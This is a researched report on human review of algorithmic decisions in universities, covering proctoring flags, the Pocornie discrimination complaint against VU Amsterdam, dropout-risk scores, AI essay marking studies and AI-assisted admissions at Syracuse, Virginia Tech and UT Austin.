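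A duty to review flags also needs a rule for when nobody reviews them. If the university withholds a mark until someone has reviewed the flag, the student suffers when the instructor lacks time, as students at Australian Catholic University did while they waited for hearings. A default that protects the student would let the flag lapse after a couple of weeks, with no withheld mark and no note on file, unless a named person had watched the clip and written down what was wrong. At an 11% review rate, about nine in ten of the flagged students who did cheat would go unpunished. But the university can reduce that number by paying for more reviewing or by setting a different kind of exam, while an innocent student has no control over either.

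ProctorU's solution was to have a trained proctor review the software's warnings before they reach the instructor. In *AI-only proctoring risky and doesn't work*, published by Times Higher Education, the company argues that a live proctor can also correct a student's behaviour on the spot, before a faculty member has to judge it. It concedes that this takes a lot of labour. The first person able to override the software is then a contractor's employee, who can dismiss false alarms such as those caused by barking dogs. The instructor gets fewer and probably better warnings, but may find it harder to reject one that another person has already endorsed.

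### Robin Pocornie's complaint against the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam

Reviewing flags after an exam does not help a student whom the software keeps out of it. Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU), took exams at home in 2020/21, monitored by Proctorio. Before she could see the questions, a face-detection algorithm had to find her in the webcam picture. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the algorithm sometimes failed to find her, and that she got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The software also ejected her from exams in progress, and she had to log in again. These were automated decisions, whereas Proctorio's flags were only recommendations.

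Pocornie suspected that the cause was her dark skin and complained to the university, which denied it. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch advocacy group, she took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body. In an interim opinion of 9 December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination and gave VU ten weeks to rebut it. According to the Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), this was the first time anyone had established a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm.

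Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software. She could show only what had happened to her, which VU did not dispute, and point to published research in which face detection performed worse on people with darker skin. The Institute accepted this evidence because the Court of Justice of the EU allows people in her position to rely on more general data. VU had better access but had made little use of it. It said its log data did not show that she was exceptionally worse off than other students, but the Institute found the data incomplete and the comparison insufficient. VU also passed on the supplier's assurance that an outside investigation had found no discrimination, but neither Pocornie nor the Institute could check the investigation because it was not public.

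The final ruling, on 17 October 2023, went mostly against her. The university's independent news outlet, Ad Valvas, reports in *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* that VU could by then attribute her login problems to other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute also did not fault VU for not testing the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university had been under pressure in the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. It did find that VU had discriminated in handling her complaint, which had lain untouched for seven months. VU apologised and said that its executive board would review the complaints procedures. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* notes that the ruling was not binding.

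The ruling does not clear the software in general. Even VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes a finding about an individual case. A direct test would have students of different skin tones log in from the same room, on the same computer, with and without glasses. A supplier or university can arrange that fairly easily, but a student cannot. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, cites the case as an example of how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove. The interim presumption did at least force VU to produce evidence it had not offered when Pocornie first complained.

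An emergency is a much weaker excuse for a university buying such software now, especially as the EU's AI Act classes exam monitoring as high-risk. The Institute has since commissioned a study of algorithms in Dutch education, which concluded that institutions should look more critically at AI and its potential to discriminate, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. For staff, the more immediate remedy is an invigilator on call who can confirm a student's identity over video and let her in. If the invigilator logs each case, the university also gains a record of which students the software fails, and can make the comparison that VU could not make at first.

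### What goes into a dropout-risk score

A dropout-risk score is much less visible to a student than a lockout by exam software, which the student notices at once. To produce the scores, the university or a company working for it fits a statistical model to the records of past students whose outcomes are known. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) lists the usual inputs as demographic, academic and engagement data. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) reports that common methods include logistic regression and random forests, and that staff receive the results through dashboards and alerts.

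Logistic regression, the simplest of these methods, gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose *z* starts at −2, an unpaid bill adds 0.8 and a failed course adds 0.6. A student with neither problem has a 12% predicted chance of dropping out, and a student with both has 35%. If the university sets its threshold for "high risk" at 30%, the second student's adviser sees a high-risk label, although about two-thirds of students like her would stay. The label would not be wrong if she graduated. Even an accurate label could lead to a bad decision if the adviser reads it as a prediction that she will fail.

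The University of Oregon's *Predicting Risk Earlier* describes a project to predict, before first-year students arrive, which of them will not return for a second term. Other systems update continually. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) reports that Georgia State University tracks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course. An alert about a recent event gives the adviser something to discuss with the student. A single score at the start of the year indicates who may be in trouble, but not when to act. Neither shows what would help, because the risk may come from something a small grant could fix, such as an unpaid bill, or from something nobody can change, such as the student's school record.

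Dropout-risk predictions are harder to check than a flag on an exam recording. If an adviser helps a high-risk student and the student stays, the score may have been wrong or the help may have worked. Effective advising can therefore make the model look less accurate.

### Race as a predictor: The Markup's 2021 investigation

In 2021, The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, examined Navigate, a product of the education company EAB that more than 500 institutions used. *Major universities using race high impact predictor student success*, a reprint of the investigation by Feathers, reports that EAB trained the models on two to more than ten years of each university's own student outcomes. Feathers obtained aggregate risk data from four large public universities: Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M. The software rated Black students high-risk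 at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities whose models The Markup examined used race as an input, and several used it as a "high impact predictor".

Advisers saw each student's risk in their chosen major rated as high, moderate or low. A function called Major Explorer showed how the risk might fall if the student changed subject. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that staff were rarely, if ever, told how the software calculated the scores or trained to interpret them. Experts feared that advisers would steer Black students out of science and mathematics. The design made such steering easy, though The Markup did not measure how many students changed subject because of it.

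It was unclear who was responsible for the use of race in the risk scores. EAB said that each university chose its own variables, and that including race was meant to expose disparities and prompt action on them. But The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that representatives of three of the four universities said they had not known exactly how the algorithms weighed race. An individual adviser had little chance of finding out if the administrators who signed the contract did not know.

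Texas A&M announced it would take the scores off advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst seemed to have hidden the scores from some users, but one professor could still see them and the university would not confirm any change. Houston changed nothing. These responses are five years old, so they are a poor guide to what advisers at those universities see today.

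Graduation rates differ between groups, so a gap in scores does not by itself prove that a model is inaccurate. Later research also found a problem with accuracy. *Study highlights inaccuracies in algorithms used to forecast student success* (UT Austin College of Education, 2024) reports that such algorithms are likely to predict worse outcomes for racially minoritised groups. Removing race from the inputs may not help much. Iris Palmer, a higher education adviser at the think tank New America, told The Markup that a model can infer race from postcode, school and family income. Education Week (2024) reports that a research team found common techniques for reducing bias in predictions of college success largely ineffective. One reason is that average admission-test scores predict later achievement well but are also closely linked to race. An adviser therefore has grounds to discount a high-risk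 label for some of her students, but she cannot tell from the label by how much.

### How advisers at Georgia State used their discretion

Much more research has gone into the accuracy of these predictions than into what advisers do with them. An exception is *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), which studied the records of a randomised trial at Georgia State. From 2016, the university assigned 520 new students to intensive advising, with early alerts and regular reviews of their degree plans, and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the intensive advising group.

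The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers contributed something that the software could not. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it works better because of that information. One adviser learned that a student could not walk far and built a timetable of nearby classrooms. The paper proves that records of students, actions and results can't establish all three conditions, so the team tested a weaker claim. They paired students whose records at enrolment were almost identical and randomly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within each pair. If the swapped actions predicted the students' later results less well than the real ones, the advisers' choices had contained information missing from the records, or had affected the results, or both.

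Five of the 20 types of action passed this test, and they made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that the advisers logged. The paper's estimate that two-thirds of interventions were plausibly expert comes from these figures. The advisers' notes offer some support, because they show different advice given to two students whom a risk score would not have usefully distinguished. One adviser agreed that a student should drop a mathematics course and take it in the summer, because she needed to give it special attention. Another student wanted a "break" from mathematics but was short of credits, and the adviser urged her to take the course anyway.

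The two-thirds figure probably overstates what advisers add to a modern system. The test gave its imaginary algorithm only what the university knew at enrolment, plus the semester, whereas a system that tracks students daily would also have their recent grades. The count also includes every action of the five types, however routine. When advisers told students to make an appointment, 109 of the 166 reasons they noted concerned low engagement, mostly that the student had missed an appointment or never booked one, which software can record. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, and that some students were simply asking for advice.

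The study also cannot show how often advisers disregarded a score, because the historical scores were unavailable. The paper recommends that future trials record the algorithm's output and how the adviser used it, which amounts to a decision log. Such a log could also reveal bad overrides. The authors cite a Kentucky study in which judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

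Advisers' discretion at Georgia State depended on small caseloads. The university had cut its ratio from 700 students per adviser to 300, and in the trial it was about 150. A half-hour meeting with every student takes an adviser 75 hours with 150 students and 350 hours with 700. Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, and only Georgia State had significant positive effects. Many of the others could not keep their advisers or maintain the ratio. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* makes a similar point about the university's main alert system. Extra advisers meant that students were contacted within about 48 hours of an alert, and those with small unpaid balances could get grants. Advising has better evidence behind it than the risk scores do, which is a reason not to buy the scores to save on advisers.

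### Correcting a score and telling the student

An adviser can ignore a risk score, but neither The Markup nor Schechtman and colleagues describe any way for her to correct one. The closest alternative is to correct the data used to calculate it. Georgia State's advisers often knew of credits earned elsewhere or placement-test results that had not yet reached the university's records. If an adviser gets the registrar to add them, the score may change when the model next runs. Most of what she learns in conversation can't be added this way. For example, she may know that a student's mother is about to lose her home, but the student may not want that recorded in a database.

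When an adviser ignores a dropout-risk score, the next adviser and anyone else with access to the dashboard will still see it and may act on it. A short note beside the score explaining why the adviser disagrees would let colleagues weigh that reason against the score. Many similar notes would give the university grounds to retrain the model.

The student may never learn that the score exists. In the Georgia State trial, advisers could see the scores but students could not. At Massachusetts Amherst, Feathers requested the scores by race under the state's public-records law. A university can tell students that it scores them without showing them their results, but a general notice does little to help a student decide whether to trust her adviser's suggestion. If the adviser recommends an easier major, the student hears friendly advice from someone who seems to know her. She has nothing to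 appeal because the university has made no formal decision.

The adviser is therefore often the only person who can open the score to challenge. If it influenced her suggestion, she could say so and ask the student what the record leaves out. Schechtman and colleagues warn that a high-risk label can stigmatise students, and a nervous first-year may take it as final. Discussing the facts behind the score, such as a failed course or an unpaid bill, would usually be kinder and more useful, because the student can dispute them or act on them. The adviser can only do this if the software shows her which facts affected the score.

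## AI marking and the examiner who checks it

An examiner who doubts an AI mark can read the answer and mark it herself, whereas an adviser can't check a dropout prediction this way. But re-marking every answer saves no time, and saving time is the usual reason for using AI to mark. The examiner therefore has to decide which marks to check closely, and whether to look at the AI's mark before or after forming her own view.

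### How a language model marks an answer

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, describe a system that marked four assessments in a machine learning course of 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students submitted notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results, charts and written argument. The instructor gives a language model a reference solution, and the model drafts a mark scheme listing possible faults and the points to deduct for each. A second pass loosens any criterion that only the reference solution would meet. In the paper's example, students remove one input from a predictive model and justify their choice. If the reference solution removes the number of bedrooms, the looser scheme also accepts any other choice that the student defends well. The instructor then edits the scheme, which took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment.

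Next, the software sends the model each student's work with the marking scheme. It groups linked questions so that a mistake carried from one answer to the next costs the student marks only once. For each question, the model returns a mark, comments, a confidence level and, where necessary, a flag for human review. The instructor sees all this beside the student's work, changes whatever she disagrees with and releases the marks.

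A person can step in at four points. Editing the mark scheme has the widest effect, because one change alters every student's mark. Approving each mark separately lets the examiner catch errors specific to one answer, but it takes far longer. Checking a sample is quicker, but the marks outside the sample are automated decisions, even if the examiner signs the full list. A student can also ask for re-marking once the marks are out, but this leaves the student to find the error.

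The same model can give the same work different marks because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hajizada and colleagues marked 23 students' homework five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, with the temperature at zero, gave 65% of students the same total every time, and no total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which did not allow that setting, gave only 13% the same total every time, and totals varied by up to five points. Both models date from 2025, but an instructor can repeat the test on a newer one. The five GPT-4.1 runs cost $12 and took less than seven minutes.

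### How closely AI marks match human ones

In Qatar, two instructors marked five students' homework without seeing each other's marks. Hajizada and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.77 between the two instructors, and 0.87 and 0.84 between the AI and each instructor, so the AI agreed with each of them at least as well as they agreed with each other. However, five students is a tiny sample, and the instructors had built the system themselves.

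Disagreement between human markers is one of the better arguments for AI marking. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, cite research that found racial and gender bias in teachers' marks, differences between marking before and after lunch, and less consistent marking as someone works through a large pile without a break. Universities can limit these problems. In the exam described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a single teaching assistant marked each question for the whole class, after marking about the first twenty answers with the instructor. They logged unusual answers so that later students with the same idea would get the same points, and the instructor audited the results. These precautions take staff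 time, and an AI marker would need most of them too.

An AI's marks can correlate well with those of human markers and still be far too low. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared recent models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. GPT-6 Sol's were 48 points lower. Marks from Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, were only 6 points lower on average, but their correlation was 0.46. The AI marks may have been lower partly because the models had no report of what happened when the code ran and used a slightly different mark scheme. Correlation is a poor test of marking because it stays the same if the AI takes 40 points off every project.

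A department can correct for an AI that marks too harshly or generously by comparing its marks with human marks on the same work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to achieve most of the possible reduction in error from this correction. But the correction can go out of date. An upgrade to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, so students marked before and after an upgrade could face different standards. The study recommends fixing the version and regularly re-marking the same set of essays. A check with only 20 essays caught four of the five shifts tested.

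Adding points to every mark does not help when an AI marks weak work too high and strong work too low. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, describes a test of three models on 761 psychology essays from three English universities. Every model gave several points less to essays that human examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. The AI matched the human degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's. The researchers suspect that these differences reflect the spread of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge. If so, the 63% is weak evidence that the AI marks well, since a marker who gives everyone a middling mark will often be right where most students deserve one. The department could stretch the AI's marks away from the middle,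 but this would also magnify its random errors.

AI marking can also err in either direction, giving marks that are too high or too low. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 bioscience essays higher marks on average than human markers did. A department therefore has to test the AI on its own assignments.

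### Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes

Faas and colleagues, at the universities of Saarland and Freiburg, asked twelve people with marking experience to check an AI's marks. The participants worked in groups of three, with two groups of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. They received a sample solution and 82 answers to two exercises, with marks from OpenAI's o4-mini. The psychology answers came from real exams, while o4-mini had written the computer science ones. The organisers told participants that exam regulations required a person to check for errors, and gave them 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

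Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient and they could not finish. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one psychologist said. Participants described feeling frustrated, stressed and useless, and some were willing to finish the checking in their free time because they felt responsible for any mistake. A few were more hopeful, and one felt safer sharing the decision with the AI.

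On reflection, participants preferred to check only some of the answers. Some would look at unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. One group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed. Others chose whatever was easiest or most fun to check. In one computer science group, a participant who focused on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away, while another who tried to save students from failing enjoyed the task more. If examiners can choose what to check, they may correct harsh marks more often than generous ones.

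The Cambridge results suggest a problem with checking only the highest and lowest AI marks. An AI that pulls marks towards the middle may give a brilliant essay 67, and an examiner who reads only the essays with the highest and lowest marks will never see it. Checking essays marked just below each class boundary, or a random sample, would catch more of these cases.

Participants said they needed a clear role, some insight into the AI's strengths and reasoning, a way to contribute something meaningful, and contact with others. Many were unsure whether they were supposed to mark or supervise. In the second session, each of the four groups drew an interface to meet these needs. All of them added ways to sort or group answers, and several included confidence scores or highlighted the words that had earned points. Two groups included progress bars, and some let the examiner add encouraging comments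 for students. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may be more pleasant to work with but could increase bias.

The most interesting proposals removed controls. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark and kept only one for finishing the whole task, because the separate buttons tempted them to re-mark everything. Some also removed the option to change a mark directly, and one group would have let the examiner ask the AI to reconsider instead. Removing the accept button might well save time, but the university would lose its record of which marks someone had read, unless the software logged every answer the examiner opened. Removing the option to change a mark is riskier, because an examiner who can only ask the AI for another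 mark can no longer override it.

The study was small and qualitative, and none of the participants had previously relied on AI for marking. The researchers analysed what participants said and drew, rather than how many wrong marks they caught. The study is good evidence that checking AI marks can be unpleasant, but it cannot show which interface would make the marks more accurate.

### When the examiner sees the AI's mark first

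Experiments with deliberate errors come closer to measuring accuracy. Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of work marked 5 out of 10 and told them, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. Half the teachers saw work that deserved 8, and the others saw work that deserved 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily calculate the correct mark. Each teacher then gave the work a mark.

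When the work deserved 8, teachers who thought a colleague had marked it ended up 1.38 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.58 for those who thought an AI had. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have left an error of 3 points, so both groups removed roughly half of it. The study's main result, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, adjusts for differences between the teachers. The plain averages differ by about 14%. When the work deserved 2, the average error was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

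The AI label made the clearest difference among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the comparisons between these groups are uncertain. A university would probably choose similar people to lead an AI marking project. The teachers' later answers suggest they let the harsh mark stand partly because they thought the AI was competent. In real marking, examiners don't have a list of correct answers, but they also don't face a mark that researchers have deliberately made wrong by three points.

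*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If an examiner performed equally well on 100 AI marks, ten of which were wrong, she would object to about four of the wrong marks and nine of the correct ones. About two-thirds of her objections would be mistaken, though her override rate of 13% might reassure a manager.

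Seeing the AI's opinion can also improve marking. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), markers received an AI score with an explanation. Experts' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. The automated scoring systems reached 0.73 on their own. Novices improved to about the level of experts. The models are old now, but the result is useful to consider alongside experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong.

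Experts can also give AI too little weight, which is why AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, and an examiner could make the same mistake. The Cambridge researchers found that the AI gave higher marks for length, vocabulary and complex sentences. If polished prose has also impressed the examiner, the AI's agreement is weak evidence of the argument's quality.

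All the teachers in the Greek experiment saw a suggested mark, so it is hard to tell how far an AI's mark moves the examiner's towards it. A later experiment with schoolteachers, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, allows that comparison because it randomly shows them no AI input, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short explanation.

Warning examiners that the AI makes errors would take almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used a classification task unrelated to marking, 93% of people who had received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. Examiners would still have to find the particular marks the AI got wrong, which is harder than noticing that it sometimes errs.

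### Marking first and comparing afterwards

If an examiner marks answers before seeing the AI's marks, those marks cannot influence her, and the AI can then be used to check her work. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022) explains why even a mediocre AI can help. Suppose an examiner marks 1,000 short answers and makes 20 careless mistakes, and an AI that is right 90% of the time marks the same answers. If their errors are unrelated, the AI's marks will differ from hers on about 98 of the 980 answers she marked correctly and 18 of the 20 she marked wrongly. By rechecking those 116 answers, she can find nearly all her mistakes. In practice, the paper's system could classify only about 60% of answers, which raised the share to recheck to about 44%. The comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that the examiner and the AI both make.

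Essays need a different rule, because examiners and AI models rarely give exactly the same mark. In their study of 70 handwritten sociology exams, Olivos and colleagues subtract the human mark from the AI's mark for each student, then calculate the average *d* and standard deviation *s* of these differences. An exam needs reassessment if its difference falls outside *d* ± 1.96*s*. These limits move with the average, so an AI that is equally harsh to everyone doesn't cause more exams to be flagged. A fixed limit, such as rechecking any difference above ten points, would flag almost every exam if the AI marked 40 points too low.

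If the differences follow a bell curve, about 5% of exams, or three or four of the 70, will fall outside the limits however well or badly the examiner has marked. The rule therefore identifies the exams with the most unusual differences but does not estimate how many marks are wrong. A department with time for more rechecks can narrow the limits.

The original examiner may not be the best person to recheck the mark. In *EduPanel*, experts often recognised a questionable AI rating but rarely revised their own. This suggests that people who have committed to a judgment may resist good advice as well as bad. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes sending large differences to another person, such as a more senior academic. That person should mark the answer before seeing either earlier mark.

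The same paper suggests having the AI draft an explanation after the examiner has entered a mark, which saves time without influencing the mark. This fits teachers' experience in another study. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 19 schoolteachers, many of whom valued the AI's comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores. One teacher had set a test worth 10 points, and the AI marked some students out of 20. However, an AI asked to justify a 5 will probably do so whether or not the answer deserved it, which could make a careless mark look well reasoned. The examiner should at least jot down her main reason before the AI drafts the explanation.

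Examiners who mark before seeing the AI's mark still have to mark everything. In Qatar, marking one assignment by hand would have taken an estimated ten hours, while a GPT-4.1 run for the whole class cost $2.41. Hajizada and colleagues did not measure how long the instructors then spent reviewing the AI's marks. They cite another trial in which teaching assistants could accept or override AI ratings and spent 24% less time on grading. This saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from the price of an AI run. A department might reasonably let examiners see the AI's mark first on weekly exercises, where errors do little harm, and have them mark first when the result counts towards a degree.

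### Why few re-marking requests prove little

None of the students in Qatar asked for re-marking in any of the four assessments. The instructors had reviewed every mark before release, so the lack of requests reflects their work as well as the AI's. Hajizada and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

Even without that review, a lack of re-marking requests would be weak evidence that the marks were correct. The class received at most 96 marks. Suppose 10% of them, about nine or ten, were wrong, and one in ten of the students affected asked for re-marking. Each mark would then have a 1% chance of leading to a request, and the chance of no requests would be 0.99 to the power of 96, or about 38%.

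Students also have little reason to report a mark that is too high, and may not notice it. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) cite research in which students were less likely to spot an automated marker's mistake when it had accepted a wrong answer. In their own randomised trial, 155 programming students used the same AI grader, and some first read about how it worked and how accurate it had been. On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated its accuracy at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 for the rest. A university should tell students how accurate its AI marking is, but a reassuring statement may reduce complaints without correcting any marks.

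A department that wants to know its error rate needs blind checks on a sample of marks, including those nobody has questioned. Requests for review still help find individual errors, if someone takes a fresh look at the work. Running the AI again is a poor substitute, particularly if it can see the first mark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores make AI judges less independent, as they can with people. The internal re-mark matters more in England and Wales because the student ombudsman will not decide what mark the work deserved.

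### Who is responsible for the final mark

The Cambridge researchers think that a person should always determine the final mark, with AI as a "second pair of eyes". Many universities have no rule requiring this. The AI ethics board of California State University Channel Islands states in *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education* (Flores, Cline and colleagues, 2026) that its own university and most others have no formal policy directly governing how academics use AI for grading. Existing rules on syllabuses and student privacy apply only indirectly.

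The board's white paper, issued for review in May 2026, recommends that AI should not replace the instructor's decision, that students should know when and how it contributes to their marks, and that it should be used with caution in high-stakes assessment. It also says that instructors and institutions "remain responsible for grading outcomes and any associated harms". The paper is non-binding guidance and does not say how the instructor and the university should divide that responsibility. A university has little reason to blame an instructor for missing errors if it gives her only 15 seconds to check each answer.

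At Channel Islands, an instructor may also be responsible for AI-assisted marks without having learned where the AI tends to go wrong, because the union agreement makes AI training voluntary for academics. The white paper recommends that universities offer such training and pilot the tools before wider use. During a pilot, the department could measure how long instructors take to check the marks properly and use the result to decide how many hours to pay them for.

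## Admissions recommendations and the staff who decide

An examiner who doubts an AI mark can check it by reading the student's answer, but an applicant's file contains no correct answer against which an admissions officer can check an AI recommendation. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Higher Ed Dive that nobody learns how the applicants a university doesn't admit would have done there. Universities also receive so many applications that it is tempting to skim some or leave them unread. Admissions systems therefore differ most in which applications a person sees and what that person can change.

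### Syracuse University: an AI summary on every application

Syracuse University, a private university in New York State, announced in November 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of undergraduate applicants' transcripts. According to Higher Ed Dive, the AI converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's school and drafts a short summary to go with the application. Staff can ask it questions about the file. They still review every application, and they alone handle the later stages, including choosing the final class.

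This design gives staff no score to overrule. They can ignore the summary, but they may not notice an error in it, especially an omission. Suppose a French applicant averages 14 out of 20, which is a good result in France, and the AI converts it to 70%. A reader who knows the French system will correct this if she opens the transcript, but one who relies on the summary will see a mediocre student. Asking the AI is a weak check because its answer may repeat the mistake. It would be safer to show the original grades beside the converted ones and let staff edit the summary, so that the next reader doesn't see the same error.

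The University of Pennsylvania also uses AI to help interpret grading scales. It describes its uses of AI as "administrative rather than evaluative" and says staff review the results before they affect an applicant's file. The staff review matters more than this description, because converting a grade can change how strong an applicant looks.

Syracuse University's *Undergraduate Admissions and Recruitment Policies* make the admissions office responsible for deciding on new applicants, following guidance from the academic deans. A lecturer who thinks the AI undervalues a qualification would therefore probably have to persuade her dean to change the guidance. That could help future applicants, but it would not give her a say in any particular case.

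### Virginia Tech: one human reader and one AI reader

Virginia Tech asks each applicant for four short essays. Two people used to score each essay, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Doing this for the 57,622 first-year applications it received for autumn 2025 would take about 460,000 readings. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that one person and one AI model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

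Under this rule, which routes essays by disagreement, every essay has a human reader. The lower threshold is stricter only if the AI makes different mistakes from the reader. Suppose an essay deserves 8 and a tired reader gives it 5. If the AI gives it 8, the three-point gap brings in another person, but if the AI gives it 7, the gap is only two and nobody questions the 5. An AI that pulls scores towards the middle, as the models in the University of Cambridge test did, would flag many very high human scores but could fail to flag a brilliant essay that the reader had thought average.

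Virginia Tech (2025) says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't give the results in its announcement or FAQs. Nor does it say there whether the reader sees the AI's score before entering her own. She should enter hers first, for the same reason that an examiner should mark first when the result matters.

Automatic essay scores can also become less useful over time. The admissions office at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used software to score the grammar and writing quality of application essays for five admissions cycles, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) reports that the university has since reversed this policy. A spokesperson said that the widespread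 use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful. If most applicants can get polished prose from a chatbot, a score for polish no longer distinguishes them. Virginia Tech's rubric may hold up better, but its model also learned from past essays. A rise in the share of essays that need a second reader could be an early sign that its scores are becoming less useful.

### The University of Texas at Austin: full reviews and quick checks

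From 2013 to 2020, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model to determine how closely staff read each PhD application. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) explain in *GRADE* that they built the model using logistic regression, the method in the earlier dropout example, and trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years. Its inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities, research area and the words in recommendation letters. Words such as "best" and "research" in a letter raised an applicant's chances, while "good" and "class" lowered them.

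The model estimated the probability that the committee would admit each applicant, not the probability that the applicant would become a good researcher. It then ranked that estimate against those for past and present applicants, converted the rank to a score out of 5, and listed the two strongest and two weakest parts of the file.

In 2013, the department had 588 applications and nine committee members to review them. The model scored 27 applicants as likely admissions (above 4.4) and 413 as likely rejections (3.83 or below). Only the 148 in between automatically received a full review, which took about 20 minutes on average. A committee member quickly checked each of the others for things the model could not use, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the referees. She could accept the model's score without entering her own, but had to carry out a full review if she disagreed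 with it. The committee reviewed 103 applications again, because they were close to the borderline or because a reviewer had disagreed significantly with the model, and then met to make the final decisions.

Reviewers could therefore override any score, but agreeing was much less work. For someone familiar with the system, a check took about a fifth as long as a full review. Each reviewer had about 46 low-scoring files, so agreeing with all the scores would take about three hours, while reviewing all the files in full would take about fifteen. A busy academic would need strong doubts about a score before doing a full review.

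Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the new process took 145 hours, compared with 549 under the old one, a saving of 74%. Their estimate excludes 150 full reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions. They consider these reviews unnecessary and report that the outcome was not affected. Including the reviews at 20 minutes each would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%. The committee members may have misunderstood the new procedure, or they may have distrusted the model and chosen to read the files in full.

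The model predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but assuming that the committee would reject everyone would have been correct 84.4% of the time. The committee could also see the scores that year, so some of the agreement may reflect the model's influence. A trial in 2012 was a fairer test because reviewers worked without seeing the model's output. If the model predicted rejection and the first reviewer also favoured it, nobody else read the file. This cut reviews by 24%, far less than the later design did, but every applicant got at least one full, independent reading.

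According to Texas Standard, the department stopped using the system in early 2020 and announced this only in a reply to critics on Twitter. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in data and software had made the system too difficult to maintain. On this account, the department dropped it for practical reasons rather than because anyone had successfully challenged it.

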